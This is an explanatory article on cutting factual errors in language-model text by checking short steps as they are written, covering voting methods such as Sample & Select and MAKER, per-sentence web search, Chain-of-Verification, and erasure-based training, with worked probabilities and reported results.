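Pausing between short chunks doesn't change how likely a model is to write any given text, so without a check at each pause, it makes as many mistakes as a model that writes without stopping. But each pause lets a program inspect the newest chunk and reject it before any later text depends on it, and rejecting chunks does change how likely each finished text is.

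### Why short steps make checking cheaper

Suppose a model writes a text in ten chunks, each with an independent 50% chance of being correct, and a checker identifies errors perfectly. If the checker checks only complete drafts, each draft passes with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the model writes 1,024 drafts on average, or 10,240 chunks. If it checks each chunk before the model writes the next, the model needs two attempts per chunk on average, or 20 chunks in all.

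Suppose a text has N chunks and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. To produce a fully correct text, the model must generate an average of N/p^N chunks if it redoes the whole draft after any error, but only N/p if each chunk is checked and redone until it is right before the next one begins.

| Chunks in the text | Accuracy per chunk | Chunks written, checking whole drafts | Chunks written, checking each chunk |
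|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10,240 | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 93 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 29 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 99% | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 23 million | 1,010 |

Most of the saving comes from keeping the good chunks. If the program stopped each draft at its first error but then started over, it would need 2,046 chunks on average, the same as the average number of coin tosses needed to get ten heads in a row. If a checker could mark the faulty chunks in a finished draft and the model replaced only those, the average would also be just 20. Checking during the writing is better than repairing afterwards only if later chunks build on earlier ones, as they do in a calculation but mostly don't in a biography.

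The example also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. A 50% success rate could instead mean that the model always gets half of the chunks right and always gets the rest wrong, in which case retrying would never produce a correct text.

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts 10% of false chunks and rejects 10% of true ones. If half of all attempted chunks are true, 90% of the accepted chunks are true, and a ten-chunk text is free of error 35% of the time, compared with 0.1% without a check. The remaining errors come from false chunks that the checker accepts, while rejecting true chunks mainly adds time.

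### Choosing the sentence that agrees with the others

One substitute for a checker is agreement between samples. If a model writes the same sentence several times, true details tend to recur and invented ones tend to vary. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, built a method called Sample & Select on this idea:

1. The model draws five versions of the next sentence, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.
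2. For each word in a version, the program counts how many of the five versions contain it. The version's score is the average of these counts.
3. Any version without both a subject and a verb gets a score of zero.
4. The program adds the version with the highest score to the text, and the model draws five versions of the sentence after it.

The program ends the text when any of the five samples would end it at that point. Suppose three versions read "Curie was born in 1867" and two read "Curie was born in 1868". The first four words appear in all five versions, so each counts 5, while the year counts 3 or 2. The versions average 4.6 and 4.4, and the program keeps 1867. If the model writes the right year 85% of the time, at least three of five samples will have it 97% of the time, so selection removes most of the error that random sampling adds.

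Malon and Zhu had Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B summarise 175 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The table shows scores from SummaC, an automatic measure of how well the article supports the summary.

| Method | Llama 2, CNN/Daily Mail | Mistral, CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 2, XSum | Mistral, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.447 | 0.423 | 0.356 | 0.413 |
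| Nucleus sampling | 0.448 | 0.412 | 0.378 | 0.387 |
| Beam search | 0.474 | 0.447 | 0.386 | 0.420 |
| Selection without conditioning | 0.510 | 0.476 | 0.394 | 0.451 |
| Sample & Select | 0.619 | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.474 |

In the version without conditioning, the model wrote five complete summaries and the program picked the best sentence at each position. The model therefore did not write later sentences as continuations of the picked ones. For Llama 2 on CNN/Daily Mail, this version achieved only about a third of the full method's gain over greedy decoding, so continuing from the chosen sentence mattered more than the choice itself. For Mistral on the same articles, it achieved nearly two thirds of the gain.

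Sample & Select improved less on other measures. On QAFactEval, which compares answers drawn from the summary with answers drawn from the article, it scored slightly higher than beam search for Llama 2 on CNN/Daily Mail (0.642 compared with 0.637) and lower for Mistral (0.557 compared with 0.608). Malon and Zhu also paid people to rate the sentences of Llama 2's summaries of 50 articles. The raters did not see summaries made with greedy decoding, so the comparison here is with beam search.

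| Share of ratings | Beam search, CNN/Daily Mail | Sample & Select, CNN/Daily Mail | Beam search, XSum | Sample & Select, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 69.0% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| Contradicted or unsupported | 12.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Meaningless | 17.4% | 14.7% | 17.1% | 14.5% |

Readers therefore saw a moderate improvement on one collection and no improvement in factual support on the other. Many of the "meaningless" sentences were openings such as "Sure!" The articles were also in the model's context throughout, which makes summarising an easier test than writing from memory.

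### A million moves without an error

Voting works much better when every step has one short correct answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution in one response rarely got past five or six disks.

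Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to the model for each move:

1. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It leaves out the rest of the history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards replies that run past 750 tokens or have the wrong format.
4. It counts identical replies as votes and draws more until one answer leads every other by k votes.
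5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins with probability

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any series of votes that the right answer wins, with w + k votes for it and w against. The probability of that series is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Switching every vote gives a series that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second for every w, so the right answer wins (p/(1 − p))^k times as often as the wrong one.

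For a whole task, the chance of success is this probability raised to the number of steps. With p = 0.99 and a million steps:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Steps that go wrong | Chance of no error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 votes takes a third more votes and nearly triples the chance of success. For a given chance of success, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a hundred times longer needs about one more vote per step at this accuracy.

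With k = 3, GPT-4.1 mini made all 1,048,575 moves in the full run without an error. Its error rate on short replies was around 1 in 1,000, for which the formula predicts a success rate of 99.9%. The hardest step took 18 rounds of voting.

The formula assumes that votes on a step are independent, so a step where the model tends to repeat the same mistake is more likely to go wrong than the average error rate suggests. Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly with such steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding malformed replies instead of repairing their format reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

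### Why longer steps cost more

If each call covers m moves, a reply is a correct vote only if all m moves are right. Long replies can go wrong in many places, so the wrong ones rarely match each other or anything else, and the program has paid for votes that settle nothing. Meyerson and colleagues derive the approximate cost of a task with s steps, where c is the cost of generating one step:

cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

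Longer replies cost more but also mean fewer calls, and these two effects cancel out. What remains is the factor 1/p^(m−1), which grows exponentially with m, because the compounding that lowers the chance of a flawless answer also raises the number of draws needed to find one. With p = 0.99 and the same k throughout, the cost relative to one move per call is:

| Moves per call | Relative cost |
|---|---|
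| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |

Calls with more moves can use a slightly smaller k, but that saves little by comparison. The formula also assumes that a reply's cost is proportional to its number of moves, but the model rereads the prompt on every call. With a long prompt and a reliable model, ten moves per call could therefore be cheaper than one.

### Searching the web after each sentence

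A vote uses only what the model already knows, whereas a search can bring in new evidence. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, had GPT-3.5 write articles one sentence at a time and checked each sentence before the next:

1. The model lists the key items in the sentence, such as names, dates and places.
2. The program rates the model's confidence in each item by the lowest probability among its tokens. An average would hide doubt about a name such as "Joe Biden", because "Biden" follows almost automatically once the model has written "Joe".
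3. For each doubtful item, the model writes a yes-or-no question and answers it from web search results.
4. If an item fails, the model rewrites the sentence using those results, and the new sentence replaces the old one in the context.

In one example, the model wrote that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida, and the program corrected this to Austin, Texas. Varshney and colleagues labelled the first five sentences of articles on 150 topics. The program reduced the share of these sentences with a hallucination from 47.5% to 14.5%. In a smaller test with Vicuna 13B on ten topics, the share fell from 56% to 18%.

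The individual parts were less reliable than you might expect from these totals. When the program checked every item, it caught 86% of the false sentences but also flagged 48% of the true ones. Rewriting fixed 57.6% of the false sentences it had caught and spoiled about 3% of the true ones it had flagged, so the false alarms created extra work but few new errors. When the model answered the questions from memory instead of searching, it caught only 64% of the false sentences.

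These rates give a rough estimate of how many false sentences would remain if the same checking and rewriting were done after the text was finished. Of every 100 sentences, 47.5 would start out false. The checker would miss 6.7 of them, rewriting would fail to fix another 17.3, and rewriting would also make about 0.8 true sentences false, leaving roughly 25 false sentences. The stepwise system left 14.5. The gap is consistent with Varshney and colleagues' argument that correcting a sentence early keeps later ones from building on the mistake. But search results that stayed in the context could also have helped, and the paper's main comparison is with uncorrected text, not with text corrected afterwards.

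Varshney and colleagues also found that false sentences were more common after earlier false ones. As with the neighbouring errors in biographies, this doesn't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

Some repairs made a sentence true but useless to the article. In an article about Harry S. Kennedy, the model wrote that he was the 35th President of the United States, and the program replaced his name with John F. Kennedy's.

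A program can also search before it accepts a sentence. In FLARE, the model drafts the next sentence, and if the draft contains low-probability tokens, the program uses it as a search query. The model then rewrites the sentence with the results in its context. This limits searches to sentences the model is unsure of, but it misses mistakes the model makes confidently. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a wrong fact stated with high confidence the worst case for such methods. These errors may also be common in large instruction-tuned models, which Yeom and colleagues found to be fairly confident even when wrong.

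A trained detector could catch some of these mistakes without a search for each sentence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to search the web for names and other entities in long answers and label the unsupported ones. Detectors trained on these labels then flag such entities token by token. Only preparing the training data requires web searches, but the detector can still be wrong about facts unlike those it learned from.

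### Checking a finished draft

Short steps can help with checking even when the model writes the whole text in one go. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had Llama 65B draft a biography, write questions about the facts in it, answer them and revise the draft. The model used no search engine or other outside source.

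The benefit depended on what was in the model's context when it answered. The joint version kept the draft, questions and answers in one context, so the model could repeat the draft's mistakes. The factored version answered each question in a separate call without the draft. A third version added a call for each fact to compare the draft with the new answer. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they come from multiplying the average number of claims by average precision.

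| Method | Precision (FActScore) | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported claims and very few of the supported ones. Another test shows why a model can usefully check itself. When Llama listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of individual questions about those people correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions on a harder list task, with a precision of 0.22 compared with 0.19. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated.

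The method needs up to 1 + s + 2f calls for a draft of s sentences and f facts. A draft with 8 sentences and 17 facts would take up to 43 calls, though many of them can run at the same time.

The writing assistant in *StepWrite* (2025) composes a draft from a user's answers to its questions, checks the draft against those answers and rewrites only the faulty passages. It makes up to ten such passes by default, which added at most seven seconds for short drafts. Because the check compares the draft only with the user's answers, it would miss a false statement by the user.

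A text still needs a final check even if its facts were checked before the writing started. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of verifiable claims and told them to write a text that added nothing else. Even the leading models of the time put unsupported material into more than 70% of their outputs. A single unsupported addition was enough for a text to count toward that figure, so most of the claims may still have been supported.

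### Training a model by erasing faulty steps

Two recent methods include the check in training. In *Erase to Improve*, Wang, An and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions that require several searches, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. After each round, a program scores the search results and the intermediate answer. If the answer is wrong, the program deletes it and the model tries again from the last good point. If only the search is poor, the program keeps the answer and deletes the query. If the first search is poor, the model starts over.

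The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model when searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, used here with a reward only for the final answer.

| Question set | PPO | With erasing |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.9% | 43.6% |
| MuSiQue | 19.6% | 24.4% |
| Bamboogle | 42.8% | 53.4% |

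The new method also rewards good intermediate steps, so erasing is not the only difference. But when Wang and colleagues switched off only the erasing of wrong intermediate answers, the HotpotQA score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell from 0.564 to 0.509. Performance also dropped sharply when a stricter threshold for searches caused more erasing, apparently because the model lost information it needed.

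The program decides what to erase by comparing each step with reference evidence and reference answers. These exist for training questions but not for new questions from users, so the trained model has to answer users' questions without this check. Even with the references, the method corrected only 9.6% of reasoning errors, 6.5% of failed searches and 2% of cases where the model had broken the question down wrongly.

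The group's next method decides what to erase without using reference answers. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, divided a model's reasoning on mathematics problems into segments and measured how uncertain the model was in each. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on other attempts at the same problem, the program erases the segment and the model rewrites it. After five erasures, the program keeps the next version regardless of uncertainty. The table shows how segment length affected Qwen3 8B's average accuracy on two years of the AIME contest, with the same total token limit for each length.

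| Segments × tokens | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 256 | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| 16 × 512 | 45.2% | 52.5% |
| 8 × 1,024 | 44.8% | 51.3% |
| 4 × 2,048 | 44.1% | 50.6% |
| 2 × 4,096 | 42.3% | 48.4% |

The 512-token segments did best on all seven mathematics tests. According to the paper, this is because very short segments break up a line of reasoning and very long ones delay the correction. But the differences are small. A contest year has only 30 problems, so four percentage points is little more than one problem.

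Wang and colleagues tested this method only on mathematical and logical reasoning. In factual prose, uncertainty is a less reliable sign of error. A model's uncertainty may be high at the start of a sentence, because there are many good ways to begin it, and low on a false date. Erasing uncertain passages would then remove variety and leave the false date in place.

### From puzzles to factual prose

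MAKER had advantages that a writer of factual prose doesn't have. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined every step in advance, and the positions of the 20 disks contained everything the model needed to know about earlier steps. A biography has no fixed sequence of steps. Its next sentence could be about the person's education or their first job, and two true sentences about the same job may share few words, so a vote that requires identical replies would rarely produce a winner.

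Meyerson and colleagues have begun to relax these conditions. In a preliminary version, models also propose ways to divide the task and vote on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication still has a single right answer. For prose, the closest equivalent is probably to vote on individual facts, such as a birth year, and then write the sentence.

Even then, voting can't correct a falsehood that most samples share. The formula for MAKER's vote also gives the result when the right answer is in the minority:

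| Chance that one sample is right | Right after a vote with k = 3 | With k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 40% | 23% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 3.6% | almost 0 |

Collecting more votes makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win. In the Towers of Hanoi, that answer was the right move at every step, so accuracy could approach 100%. In factual recall, the most probable answer can be wrong. If a calibrated model gives its most probable answer a probability of 60% on each of many questions, the program will select that answer however many votes it collects, and the answer will be true on only 60% of the questions. Voting removes errors caused by random sampling but not the ones that greedy decoding would make.

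In at least some tasks, separate outputs often share the same falsehoods. In the picture descriptions that Zheng and colleagues studied, most false mentions recurred in another description of the same photograph. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models so that errors are less similar. That should help with mistakes triggered by a particular wording, but less with a falsehood that several models have learned from the same sources.

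Outside evidence can correct a shared falsehood, but each new attempt gives the checker another chance to accept a false chunk. The checker described earlier accepts 10% of false chunks and rejects 10% of true ones. If only 2% of the model's chunks on an unfamiliar subject are true, the program will accept one after about nine attempts on average, and the accepted chunk will be false 84% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts, and leaving the chunk out once the limit is reached, would prevent many of these errors.

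Leaving out everything a checker rejects also removes true claims, since search-based checkers such as VeriScore are often wrong about the claims they reject.

Selection by agreement can also favour text with less detail. Suppose two samples read "Curie was a scientist born in 1867", two read "Curie was a scientist born in 1868" and one reads "Curie was a scientist". Under Sample & Select's rule, each sentence with a year scores 4.3 and the one without scores 5. The program therefore keeps the sentence found in only one of the five samples, because that sentence omits the disputed year. This may be sensible for a single doubtful date, but over a whole text it could remove much of what a reader wanted to know.

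Dhuliawala and colleagues compared methods on biographies written by GPT-3, and their results show how large this loss can be. The agreement filter in the table is SelfCheckGPT, which removes sentences that conflict with other samples from the same model. The last column is again approximate.

| Method | Precision | Claims per biography | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.3% | 15.6 | 7.1 |
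| Agreement filter | 61.7% | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Agreement filter, strictest setting | 76.5% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 68.6% | 9.0 | 6.2 |

The strictest filter has the highest precision, but it leaves about two supported facts per person. Chain-of-Verification keeps nearly three times as many, probably because it can replace a wrong detail instead of deleting the sentence that contains it.
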